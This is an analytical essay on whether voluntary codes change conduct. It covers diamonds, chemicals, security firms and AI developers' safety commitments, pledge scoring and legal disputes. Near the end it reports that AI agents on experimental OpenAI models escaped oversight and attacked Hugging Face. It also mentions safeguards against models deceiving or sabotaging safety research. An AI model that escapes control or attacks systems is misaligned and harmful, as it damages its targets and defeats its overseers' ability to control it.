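Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law in that case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The judge found undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The government had written in its own memorandum that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The judge concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech.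 The department had also kept negotiating, and the day after the formal designation one of its officials wrote to Anthropic that they were "very close". The judge noted that the department remained free to choose another AI supplier.

The other designation rested on a broader 2018 law, and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the reasoning. The law covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that it applies even if that person has good intentions. Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely, but it would train the next version, and the department could not keep using an old one forever. The majority also found that the department acted because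 Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulation" to mean deliberate and deceptive subversion, which does not describe a company that openly enforces its own restrictions. Hers seems the more natural reading of a law about sabotage, although the majority's point about future versions is a real difficulty for any buyer of AI.

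On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic remains excluded from the department's supply chain, but the California court has struck down the wider ban on contractors' dealings with the company.

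If a buyer like this takes K away from a company for complying, the company is better off keeping its promise only when c + K < p × L. In the invented example above, a client that withdrew $150,000 of business from any security firm that followed the Code would raise the cost of complying to $350,000, more than the $300,000 the firm could expect to lose by cheating.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic kept both limits anyway, and said that giving them up would betray its founding purpose. It may also have expected to gain the trust of other customers and its own staff. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.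 Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

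## Whether the codes changed conduct

Buyers and lawmakers can penalise broken promises, but that doesn't mean conduct improves. Researchers usually measure a code's effect by comparing the places or companies it covers with similar ones it doesn't. Among the four codes, economists have done this only for the Kimberley Process. The best comparison of companies comes from a chemical industry programme, and there is much less evidence on private security and mining.

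### Battles near diamond rivers

If Kimberley worked, fighting should have declined most in places where rebels could dig up diamonds with simple tools. *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?* (Binzel, Fehr and Link, 2024) tests for that pattern across Africa from 1997 to 2013.

Binzel and colleagues divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometres on each side and dropped those with very little land, which left 10,128. To find which squares had river diamonds, they used a geological map by another researcher, Anouk Rigterink, who had located the ancient rock in which diamonds reach the surface and followed nearby rivers downstream for up to 600 kilometres. Such rivers ran through 689 squares. A map of working mines would have been misleading, because a war can close a mine and a rebel group can open one.

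Binzel and colleagues used ACLED, a database of violent events, to record whether each square had at least one battle in each year. This gave them 172,176 observations.

| Share of squares with a battle in an average year | 1997–2000 | 2002–2005 | 2006–2009 | 2010–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River-diamond geology (689 squares) | 8.6% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| All other squares (9,439) | 3.6% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 5.1% |

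About 59 of the 689 diamond squares had a battle in a typical year before the scheme, compared with about 26 a year in 2002–2005. Some of that decline might have happened anyway, so the economists subtracted the change in the other squares, a method called difference-in-differences. The share of squares with a battle fell by 4.8 percentage points among the diamond squares and by 0.5 among the others, which leaves about 4.3 points that a continent-wide trend can't explain.

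Their full model does the same thing with more care:

battle = usual level in that square + level across Africa that year + β × (diamond square in that period)

Here β is the extra change in diamond squares relative to 2001, the last year before countries began to carry out the scheme. Binzel and colleagues estimated a fall of 5.5 percentage points in 2002–2005, 6.5 in 2006–2009 and 7.2 in 2010–2013. Since the original figure was 8.6%, the first estimate means that the scheme more than halved the frequency of battles in diamond areas. The researchers regard this as a lower bound because many of the 689 squares probably have no diggers and dilute the average.

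### How well the result holds up

The method assumes that diamond areas were not already becoming more peaceful before Kimberley. The evidence is consistent with this, since the gap between diamond squares and other squares in 1997–2000 was not significantly different from the gap in 2001.

Binzel and colleagues also compared diamonds with gold, which people dig out of African rivers in much the same way but which Kimberley doesn't cover. If something else, such as better policing, had made small-scale mining areas more peaceful, gold areas should have become more peaceful too. The researchers found no such change in the 4,405 squares suitable for river gold.

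They also repeated the main analysis without the squares where companies could mine diamonds from solid rock, because new anti-bribery enforcement and industry standards were affecting large mining companies at the time. In another version they allowed for weather, terrain and each country's own trend, and compared diamond squares only with other squares in the same country and year. They also used a different conflict database, UCDP, which leaves out conflicts with fewer than 25 battle deaths a year.

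The most important version leaves out Angola and Sierra Leone, where diamonds paid for much of the fighting in wars that ended in 2002.

| Version of the analysis | Fall in 2002–2005, compared with 2001 | Fall in 2002–2005, compared with 1997–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 5.5 points | 4.4 points |
| Without squares suited to industrial diamond mines | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| With weather, terrain and country trends | 4.5 | 2.7 |
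| With the UCDP database | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Without Angola and Sierra Leone | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The middle column gives the published estimates. The right-hand column, calculated by subtracting figures in the same published table, uses the average of the four earlier years as its baseline. (The 4.4 in its first row differs from the 4.3 above because of rounding.) Diamond areas were unusually violent in 2001, so comparing later years with that year alone makes the fall in violence look larger.

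The choice of starting point hardly matters for the main estimate, since a fall of 4.4 points is still about half of 8.6, but it matters a lot when Angola and Sierra Leone are excluded. Diamond squares in the rest of Africa improved by only about 1 point in 2002–2005 relative to the late 1990s, and by 2.2 and 2.7 points in the next two periods. These estimates are imprecise, and even the published estimate of 2.8 points loses statistical significance under one of Binzel and colleagues' adjustments for wars that spread across neighbouring squares.

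The timing also casts doubt on the Kimberley scheme's effect. Sierra Leone's government declared its war over in January 2002. Angola's army killed the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi that February, and a ceasefire followed in April. The scheme formally began in January 2003, but Binzel and colleagues count 2002 as its first year because the participants agreed that March that countries able to issue certificates should start immediately. The estimated fall in 2002 was already 4.2 points, most of the average for the whole period, and a certificate introduced that spring can hardly have caused the defeat of an army that was already collapsing. Earlier United Nations sanctions on Angolan and Sierra Leonean diamonds may have helped, though smugglers evaded them easily.

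Outside those two countries, the pattern fits the scheme better. The estimated fall was 1.6 points in 2002, too small to distinguish from zero, and grew every year to 4.1 points in 2005. We would expect something like this from controls that governments took a few years to set up, but also from the peace agreements in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Liberia, which came in the same years. Allowing for each country's trend accounts for a peace that reaches the whole country equally. But rebels who had camped on diamond fields would leave them when they disarmed, so peace could affect those fields more than the rest of the country. Binzel and colleagues did not publish the most demanding test, which would both leave out Angola and Sierra Leone and allow for country trends.

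The estimated benefit grew between 2002–2005 and 2010–2013 because battles became much more common elsewhere in Africa and only slightly more common in diamond squares. The larger estimate reflects a lasting effect of Kimberley only if the newer wars would otherwise have spread to diamond areas at the same rate as elsewhere. Allowing for country trends reduces the estimate for 2010–2013 from 7.2 points to 2.9.

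The Kimberley Process probably reduced fighting, but by less than the headline figure. The evidence for its effect is still better than the evidence for the other three codes.

### What other researchers found about Kimberley

In an unpublished paper, the economist Ian Heffernan compared countries with river diamonds to a weighted mixture of other countries, chosen to resemble them before the scheme began. Heffernan also found that Kimberley reduced conflict. But Africa has few countries with river diamonds, and their civil wars ended for many reasons, so a comparison of countries is less convincing than one of small squares.

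In *This Mine is Mine!*, Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017) reported less encouraging results. They showed that violence near African mines rises when the world price of the local mineral rises, and they tested whether Kimberley weakened that link for diamonds. They found either no effect or a small reduction of marginal statistical significance. They advised caution because they had few diamond mines to compare and because diamonds vary so much in quality that they have no single world price. Their data also covered mostly industrial mines, while Kimberley mainly targeted mining by hand, so their result is weak evidence against Binzel and colleagues.

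The same paper also found that when a rebel group captured a mining area, its fighting elsewhere in the country roughly tripled the following year, at distances of up to 1,000 kilometres. Kimberley could therefore have worked by cutting rebels off from diamond money, and if it did, some of the reduction in fighting would have been far from any diamond river. Binzel and colleagues would have missed that reduction because they used those distant squares as their comparison group.

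Borsky and Leiter (2022), in *International trade in rough diamonds and the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, found that two countries traded more diamonds with each other when both belonged to the scheme, and that the scheme reduced exports from countries with continuing internal conflicts. These trade findings are also what we would expect if the ban on trade with outsiders, rather than the promise, caused most of the scheme's effect.

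### Harm that the battle data leave out

ACLED defines a battle as a violent clash between two organised armed groups, so the killings at Marange in 2008, when soldiers shot unarmed diggers, would not count against Kimberley in this research. Binzel and colleagues chose battles because the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds concerns rebels. This is a fair test of whether Kimberley did what governments designed it to do, but it doesn't measure whether life became safer for people who live near diamonds.

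ACLED has a separate category for violence against civilians, so someone could repeat the analysis with it. For now, the evidence on state abuse consists mainly of surveys of reports by governments and campaign groups. Schulte and Paris (2020), in *Blood Diamonds*, estimated from such reports that one in five diamonds mined in 2017, or one in ten by value, may have come from unethical conditions. Child labour and slavery were the most common abuses, and Angola had the worst record. The estimate is rough, because countries with bad mines also have better ones and nobody tracks which mine each stone came from. The Kimberley Process reports that 99.8% of the rough diamond trade is free of conflict diamonds, but both figures can be right because they use different definitions.

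The study period also ends just as rebels took over the Central African Republic in 2013. That takeover is the best test of whether Kimberley can cut off a rebel movement that already holds diamond fields. Smuggling continued despite the export ban. After the scheme fully lifted the ban in November 2024, the Belgian research group IPIS protested that armed groups were still exploiting parts of the trade (Jeffay 2025, *Conflict Diamonds*). Including later years could therefore make the effect look smaller.

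### Responsible Care and its non-members

Kimberley is a scheme for governments, backed by a ban on trading rough diamonds with countries outside it. Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, is a much closer match for codes that companies join. The industry adopted it in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The trade association required its members to take part. They promised to improve their environmental and safety practices, but in the early years they assessed their own progress and faced no outside audits or explicit sanctions.

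Researchers could test it because, from 1987, American law required factories above a certain size to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public register, whether or not they had signed up to a voluntary code. Andrew King and Michael Lenox used the register in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) to follow about 3,600 plants over a decade. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry.

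Emissions fell across the industry, so the fall in members' emissions does not prove that Responsible Care worked. King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members. If anything, members improved more slowly. Dirtier companies had also been more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from looking respectable.

That last finding makes the comparison harder to interpret, because dirty companies may differ from clean ones in ways that also affect how fast they improve. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this by using outside pressures that made some companies more likely to join. Their result was worse for the programme, with plants owned by members releasing about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members.

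The same two economists found the opposite effect on accidents. They estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every hundred plants, a cut of more than two-thirds. One possible explanation is that managers had their own reasons to use the programme's safety advice, because an explosion destroys a company's equipment, kills its workers and attracts news coverage. Slightly higher emissions cost the company very little. On this view, a weak code can help companies do what they already want to do, but achieves little where doing the right thing costs money and nobody is checking. Both results depend on how well the economists corrected for self-selection, and the accident estimate is large enough to be a little suspicious.

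Early Responsible Care had much in common with the Seoul commitments, under which companies also judge their own progress and face no fixed penalty.

### No comparison of security firms

No published study appears to compare how often ICoCA members and non-members shoot, beat or abuse people. Researchers have compared what certified firms publish, and ICoCA's visits show some of what guards do. But neither source is enough to measure the effect of membership without data on comparable firms outside the association.

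The obstacle is partly a lack of data, because security companies have no equivalent of the toxic chemicals register. *The Private Security Events Database* is the most serious attempt to fill the gap. It compiles reports of events involving private security firms in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia between 1990 and 2012. Researchers could use it to see which firms had been involved in violence before the code existed, and perhaps to compare early signatories with other firms in the two years after November 2010. It can't show what ICoCA achieved, because ICoCA opened in September 2013. It also leaves out Iraq and Afghanistan, whose wars gave rise to the code.

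Even with newer data, a simple count would mislead in two ways. Better reporting could make ICoCA's members look more violent just as their guards became less so, and companies that already behave better may be the ones that join. Berman and colleagues found that price rises caused less violence around mines whose owners belonged to the International Council on Mining and Metals, which promotes responsible conduct. But areas where those companies worked had been half as likely to see conflict even before the council was founded in 2001, so a careless researcher could have credited the council with a difference that predated it.

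A better study design would be possible because ICoCA certified companies slowly, so they passed their audits in different years. A researcher could compare each company's record before and after its audit with the records of companies still waiting for theirs. This would control for lasting differences between companies, as Binzel and colleagues did for squares.

There might be enough companies to detect an effect of certification. Suppose, using invented rates, that a company without a certificate has one serious incident every five years on average, and that certification halves that rate. The 85 companies with certificates in October 2025 would then have eight or nine incidents a year, and the 92 others about eighteen. Two or three years of complete records would probably reveal the difference. Nobody has such records, but ICoCA could require members to report every shooting and serious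 injury in a common format and let researchers use the results. Clients would have to demand the same reports from non-members, perhaps by asking for them in tenders.

### The Voluntary Principles in Colombia and Mozambique

In the 25 years the Voluntary Principles have been in force, no one has published a comparison of abuse around members' and non-members' sites. Members commissioned the Norwegian research institute Fafo to assess the Principles' effects. The project page, *Assessing the Impacts of the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights*, lists the work as completed but gives no findings, so the remaining evidence is case studies.

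In a master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, *The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights*, Seguin (2009) examined BHP Billiton, Occidental Petroleum and Talisman Energy in Colombia, where oil and mining companies worked amid a civil war, often under army protection. Seguin studied each company's policies, past controversies and application of the Principles at its operations, and scored it on indicators drawn up for the purpose. Overall, the companies had somewhat improved how they managed security and human rights risks, which Seguin took as evidence that they had not joined just for publicity.

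That conclusion is reasonable, but all three companies were members, so the thesis can't show whether a non-member in Colombia would have made the same changes. Occidental and Talisman had also faced lawsuits in American courts over abuses by armed forces near their operations, in Talisman's case in Sudan. Their lawyers might well have insisted on new procedures even if the Principles had never existed. Better risk management is also mostly a change in how a company works, and it may not have led soldiers to kill fewer villagers.

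The soldiers are the main difficulty in Mozambique, where companies began developing large gas fields in a province with an Islamist insurgency. *Mozambique and the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights* (Vandome and Vines, 2021), written for the London institute Chatham House, found that several companies had put the Principles into their codes of conduct and their agreements with the government. Vandome and Vines thought this could improve security and relations with local people, but they expected the benefits to remain "small-scale, short-term and inconsistent" without leadership from the government.

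A gas company can pay for human rights training for the soldiers who guard its site, but the army may move those soldiers to another province a month later and send untrained replacements. The company doesn't choose the officers or decide whether to prosecute a soldier who kills someone. Vandome and Vines therefore want training across the whole army, and a free press that can report when it fails. They also conclude that even government membership would not be enough to improve human rights much.

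Both authors favour the Principles and wrote partly to persuade Mozambique to join, which makes their doubts about company membership more credible. They did not count abuses near members' and non-members' sites. Freeman, who led the original talks, has acknowledged that it is hard to show that a commitment prevented a violation or saved a life.

### Laws after the Montreux Document

Governments support the Montreux Document, so any effects should show in their laws. The Geneva centre DCAF reviewed the supporting states' progress in 2013. Some states had rules for licensing security firms and some set conditions in their contracts, but DCAF found gaps at almost every stage. Many states had not clearly decided which tasks private firms may perform. Their laws often did not cover companies working abroad, licensing offices lacked staff and money, and few governments monitored firms after licensing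 them. Victims still had trouble bringing a case.

DCAF looked at laws and at governments' reports on their own practice. These sources can establish whether a country has a licensing office, but they are much weaker evidence of whether that office ever refuses anyone. Switzerland, for example, has a detailed law, but its foreign ministry has prohibited almost nothing.

It is also hard to tell which laws came from the Montreux Document. The United States Congress ordered new rules for security contractors in combat zones in January 2008, eight months before governments agreed on the document, and the Nisour Square shootings had already given it enough reason to act. Switzerland's law is more likely to have come from the document, because its government had campaigned for the same standards internationally and would have been embarrassed to have no law of its own. For most of the 61 supporters,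 nobody has traced a change in law to the document, let alone shown that the change prevented any violence.

### MSI Integrity's verdict on 40 initiatives

MSI Integrity, the nonprofit that found many such schemes had no way to hear complaints, made a much broader judgement in July 2020. Its report *Not Fit-for-Purpose* drew on a decade of work on 40 initiatives and concluded that these initiatives can be valuable places for learning and building trust but "should not be relied upon for the protection of human rights" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *MSI Integrity report finds corporate oversight initiatives fail to detect remedy abuses*).

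MSI Integrity began at Harvard Law School between 2010 and 2013, after campaigners and officials said they needed someone independent to find out whether such initiatives worked. MSI Integrity's director, Amelia Evans, argued that the initiatives were "destined to fail", even if nobody had designed them to, because companies had come to dominate them, according to *Clinic-incubated org documents systemic failure of business and human rights tool*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The organization wants governments to regulate companies properly. It also wants the legal form of the corporation changed so that workers and communities have a say in decisions that affect them.

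MSI Integrity mainly reviewed documents. According to its *Not Fit-For-Purpose Datasets*, staff went through the policies and public materials of all 40 initiatives and recorded their standards, monitoring, complaint procedures and any recent assessments of their impact. They invited the initiatives to check the results, and 21 responded.

A review like this is useful for finding what a scheme lacks. A scheme with no complaints procedure, for example, can't provide a remedy through one. The review is much less reliable for measuring a scheme's effect, which it can overstate or understate. The palm oil roundtable's complaints procedure looked excellent on paper but hardly ever produced a remedy. For many years the Kimberley Process had no headquarters, staff or budget and hardly ever removed a participant, yet it still seems to have reduced battles near diamond rivers.

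Freeman answered the report on the blog of Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Freeman had helped found or run four of these initiatives, including the Voluntary Principles, and thought it was too early to give up on them. Their founders meant them to supplement governments that could not or would not act, and never expected them to replace the law. Freeman conceded that the Voluntary Principles were not transparent or accountable enough to outsiders, and wanted all four initiatives to take the criticisms seriously.

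Defenders of the initiatives could go further and object that MSI Integrity judged discussion forums as if they were regulators. Freeman doesn't quite say this, and in fact maintains that the four have well-developed means of holding companies to account. MSI Integrity's choice of cases also weakens the objection, because it examined only initiatives that had set standards and created some mechanism, such as monitoring or reporting, to assure outsiders that members were following them. Since these initiatives offer the public that assurance, it is fair to test it.

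The two sides agree on more than the report's title suggests. Both think companies and campaigners can learn from meeting, and both also want binding laws. They disagree mainly about whether a weak initiative helps bring about such laws or gives governments an excuse to wait, and neither offers much evidence. The Voluntary Principles and Switzerland's security law somewhat support Freeman's side, since lenders and lawmakers later borrowed from voluntary texts. The twenty-year deadlock over conflict diamonds supports the other side.

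### The evidence for each code

The confidence ratings below concern the code's effect on harm, not whether its members have the right policies.

| Code | Best evidence | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimberley Process | Binzel and colleagues: diamond and other areas of Africa before and after the scheme | Battles in diamond areas fell by 5.5 points from 8.6%; by 2.8 points without Angola and Sierra Leone | Moderate that it reduced battles, low on how much; no comparable evidence on abuse by states |
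| ICoC and ICoCA | Studies of documents and a few site visits; no comparison of members with non-members | Effect unknown | Very low |
| Voluntary Principles | Seguin on three companies in Colombia; Vandome and Vines on Mozambique | Somewhat better risk management; limited benefits where the government does not take part | Low to moderate that companies changed procedures; very low that abuse fell |
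| Montreux Document | DCAF's review of supporting states | Some new laws, with large gaps in licensing, monitoring and remedies | Low that it changed laws beyond Switzerland; very low that it reduced violence |
| Responsible Care (for comparison) | King and Lenox; Gamper-Rabindran and Finger: members' plants and non-members' plants | No improvement in pollution and possibly a worsening; fewer accidents | Moderate on pollution; low to moderate on accidents |

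## How far AI developers have kept their commitments

Several groups have checked whether AI developers kept the promises they made in 2023 and 2024. The groups relied mostly on documents the companies published, so the results mainly describe compliance on paper. Nobody has measured whether the promises prevented any harm.

### The White House pledges, item by item

The most systematic check of AI developers' commitments, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers the pledges made to the Biden White House. It scored 16 companies: the first seven signatories and nine that joined later, including Apple, IBM and Nvidia. It split the eight pledges into 30 items and gave a company one point for each item that public evidence showed it had met by the end of 2024.

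The average score was 53.3%, though the paper's summary gives it as 54%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Nine other companies scored between 37% and 53%. Apple, which made the pledges only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%.

The item on insider theft shows how the scoring worked. As part of the pledge to protect model weights, the companies promised "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to catch employees who try to steal the weights. Wang and colleagues gathered each company's policies, technical reports and blog posts, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. Two of them separately gave each company a one or a zero, with a source and a quotation, and the whole team settled any disagreement. Anthropic was the only one of the 16 companies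 to get the point. Its published security standard mentions an insider risk programme. Amazon got a zero because the researchers found nothing about such a programme for Nova, its main model, and Adobe got a zero because they found nothing relevant at all.

Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, so it probably has some way to catch thieves on its staff. But a company that doesn't disclose its programme scores zero, just like a company that has none. Wang and colleagues argue that this is fair because the companies made their promises publicly and could probably disclose more without hurting themselves. They concede that only the pledge on public reporting promised any disclosure, and that a company may have security reasons for silence. The method can also be too generous, since a company that describes a programme gets the point whether or not the programme catches anyone.

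The pledge to protect model weights scored lowest, averaging 17%, with eleven companies at zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the companies' individual scores. The pledge to reward outsiders who find flaws averaged 34%, with eight companies at zero.

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated images and sound, but the 92% result is inflated because companies without models that generate these got the points automatically, as Amazon did for sound. Among the eight companies that did have models generating images or sound, the average was 84%. By contrast, companies that train few models of their own still got zeros for not describing how they protect model weights.

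The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, but they would have agreed on about half by tossing coins. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. For instance, the companies promised to empower their "trust and safety teams", but the White House text does not specify how much power such a team needs.

### Who published a Seoul framework

The Seoul commitments include one promise that anyone can check: each signatory would publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) dates to 10–11 February 2025. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024. Magic, Nvidia, MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, and MLex (2025) reported that the British government added Chinese companies to the list on 7 February, three days before the summit.

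In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluator METR tracks what the signatories have published. The table sorts the companies listed there by when they signed.

| Status in December 2025 | Original 16 | Later 4 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Published something narrower (IBM, Samsung) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Published nothing | 4 | 2 | 6 |

METR (2025) counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, including a draft from xAI, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still gave the figure as twelve that December. So 60% of the signatories had published by roughly the time they had promised, and by METR's count none of the others had published by the end of 2025. No later full count appears to be public.

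The six that published nothing are 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Inflection had largely stopped training large models before it signed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the six include all three Chinese signatories. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it signed the EU's code of practice, which requires it to give one to the AI Office.

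The deadline probably made a difference. METR's comparison of safety frameworks covered three companies in August 2024 and twelve by March 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* dates over half of the frameworks to 2025. California had not yet passed its law, so that law cannot explain the increase, though European rules were already on the way. This is better evidence of an effect than the White House scores, but the effect is on publishing frameworks, which a company can do without becoming any safer.

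### Grading the frameworks

The newest grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, on a scale from F (0) to A+ (4.3).

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Grade for safety framework |
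|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The overall grade does not measure how well a company keeps its promises, because companies also gain credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A developer could keep every promise and still lose marks on both. The framework column comes closer to measuring this, but Z.ai and Alibaba scored above an F there without publishing a framework, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having safety teams.

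The Future of Life Institute publishes only the average of its reviewers' grades, so outsiders cannot tell how far the reviewers disagreed. The reviewers also decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. Their comments show some differences. On risk assessment, two reviewers singled out OpenAI for covering the widest range of dangers, while another praised Anthropic for testing whether its models scheme and whether they can do AI research. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

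The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but the field is small. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, is president of the advocacy group Encode, whose general counsel publicly suggested in July that OpenAI had crossed a limit in its own framework.

For the framework grades, the institute used criteria and evidence from SaferAI, a nonprofit whose own scores look much harsher. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

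The 34% that Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic is compatible with its B-. They compared the young AI industry with much older ones, and they graded Anthropic's policy before the company rewrote it in February 2026. Both sets of graders ranked Anthropic first, and that agreement is more informative than either score.

The low scores partly reflect wording that makes a broken promise hard to prove. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. Many wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate". A company that briefly considers a pause and then continues has kept that promise. Stelling and colleagues graded only the text, so a developer could score well without running any of the tests it describes.

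The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the original sixteen signatories just after the Paris deadline and found that ten, including Meta and xAI, had not fully met the Seoul commitment. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Since METR lists ten of the same sixteen as having a framework, four companies must have published one that the Midas Project considered incomplete.

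### Late documents from Google and xAI

In the White House pledges, Google promised to publish a report with each significant new model. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without one. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that a report would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short report about three weeks after the release, well before general availability in June.

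In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and the company replied that it was honouring them. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right. Google's distinction between an experimental release and a full one is weak, because the public was already using the model in March. Still, Google did publish the document, and did so earlier than it had said it would.

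xAI met the Paris deadline with a draft that covered only future models it had not begun to develop. The company promised a revised version within three months, let that date pass without any public explanation, and published a full framework in August 2025. METR now counts xAI among the twelve companies that published, though its framework for actual models came six months late.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

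In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work on long tasks by itself. It was the first model the company treated as being at the "High" danger level for cybersecurity in its framework. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company did this without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had then ignored another part of the same framework. It requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop those models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before the release, and argued that this violated California's SB 53.

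OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, OpenAI's interpretation was that the framework requires the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to act independently over long periods. OpenAI had stated this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model.

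OpenAI may well have meant this all along, but outsiders learned how it interpreted the rule only when it released the model that the rule might have delayed. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, whereas a company that writes a safety framework also interprets it and benefits from the interpretation. California's attorney general could take the question to court, but there appears to be no public ruling on this release. Stelling and colleagues had noted two months earlier that it was unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53.

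In September, the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). This accusation needs much less interpretation than the one in February, because the main question is whether a document exists.

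### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious dispute concerns models that OpenAI had not released. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days.

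One of the two OpenAI promises at issue is in its framework, which requires the company to have specified safeguards in place before it continues developing a model with "Critical" cybersecurity abilities, the level above High. In the April 2025 version, a model is Critical if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Encode's general counsel and the head of the Midas Project both told Fortune (2026) that the model behind the attack seemed to meet the definition. Whether it did depends partly on how well Hugging Face had defended itself, which is hard for outsiders to judge.

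The other promise concerns supervision. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. According to the state, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. That account, if true, may rebut a charge of deliberate concealment, but it is hard to reconcile with constant oversight.

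This dispute has gone further than any other. In August, a group of state attorneys general warned in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that the company might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection law. They cited press reports that some earlier tests had run with monitoring systems disconnected. California sued in November, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). On the first page of its complaint, the state cites its older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, not SB 53. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

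Counting accusations is a poor way to judge which developer is least reliable, because it favors the companies that promised least. OpenAI appears in all of the 2026 disputes described here, but it also publishes detailed rules and releases many models, and watchdogs follow it closely. Mistral has not published a framework, so nobody can accuse it of crossing a threshold in one.

### Promises the companies kept

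Many of the promises companies kept were easy to keep. All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, which they also do to sell those models. All but Apple listed prohibited uses. Amazon said it puts a digital watermark in every image and video that Nova produces.

OpenAI and Anthropic took the harder step of agreeing to let the US government's AI safety institute test their models. Wang and colleagues found no other company that shared non-public information with the government in this way. The institute later tested models from both companies.

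OpenAI has also reported regularly on criminals and governments that misuse its products. The Future of Life Institute lists nine such reports between February 2024 and February 2026, with details of the accounts OpenAI had closed. There is less evidence that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have kept their agreement to warn each other about dangerous flaws and abilities. The Frontier Model Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, but did not say which members had done so or what they had shared.

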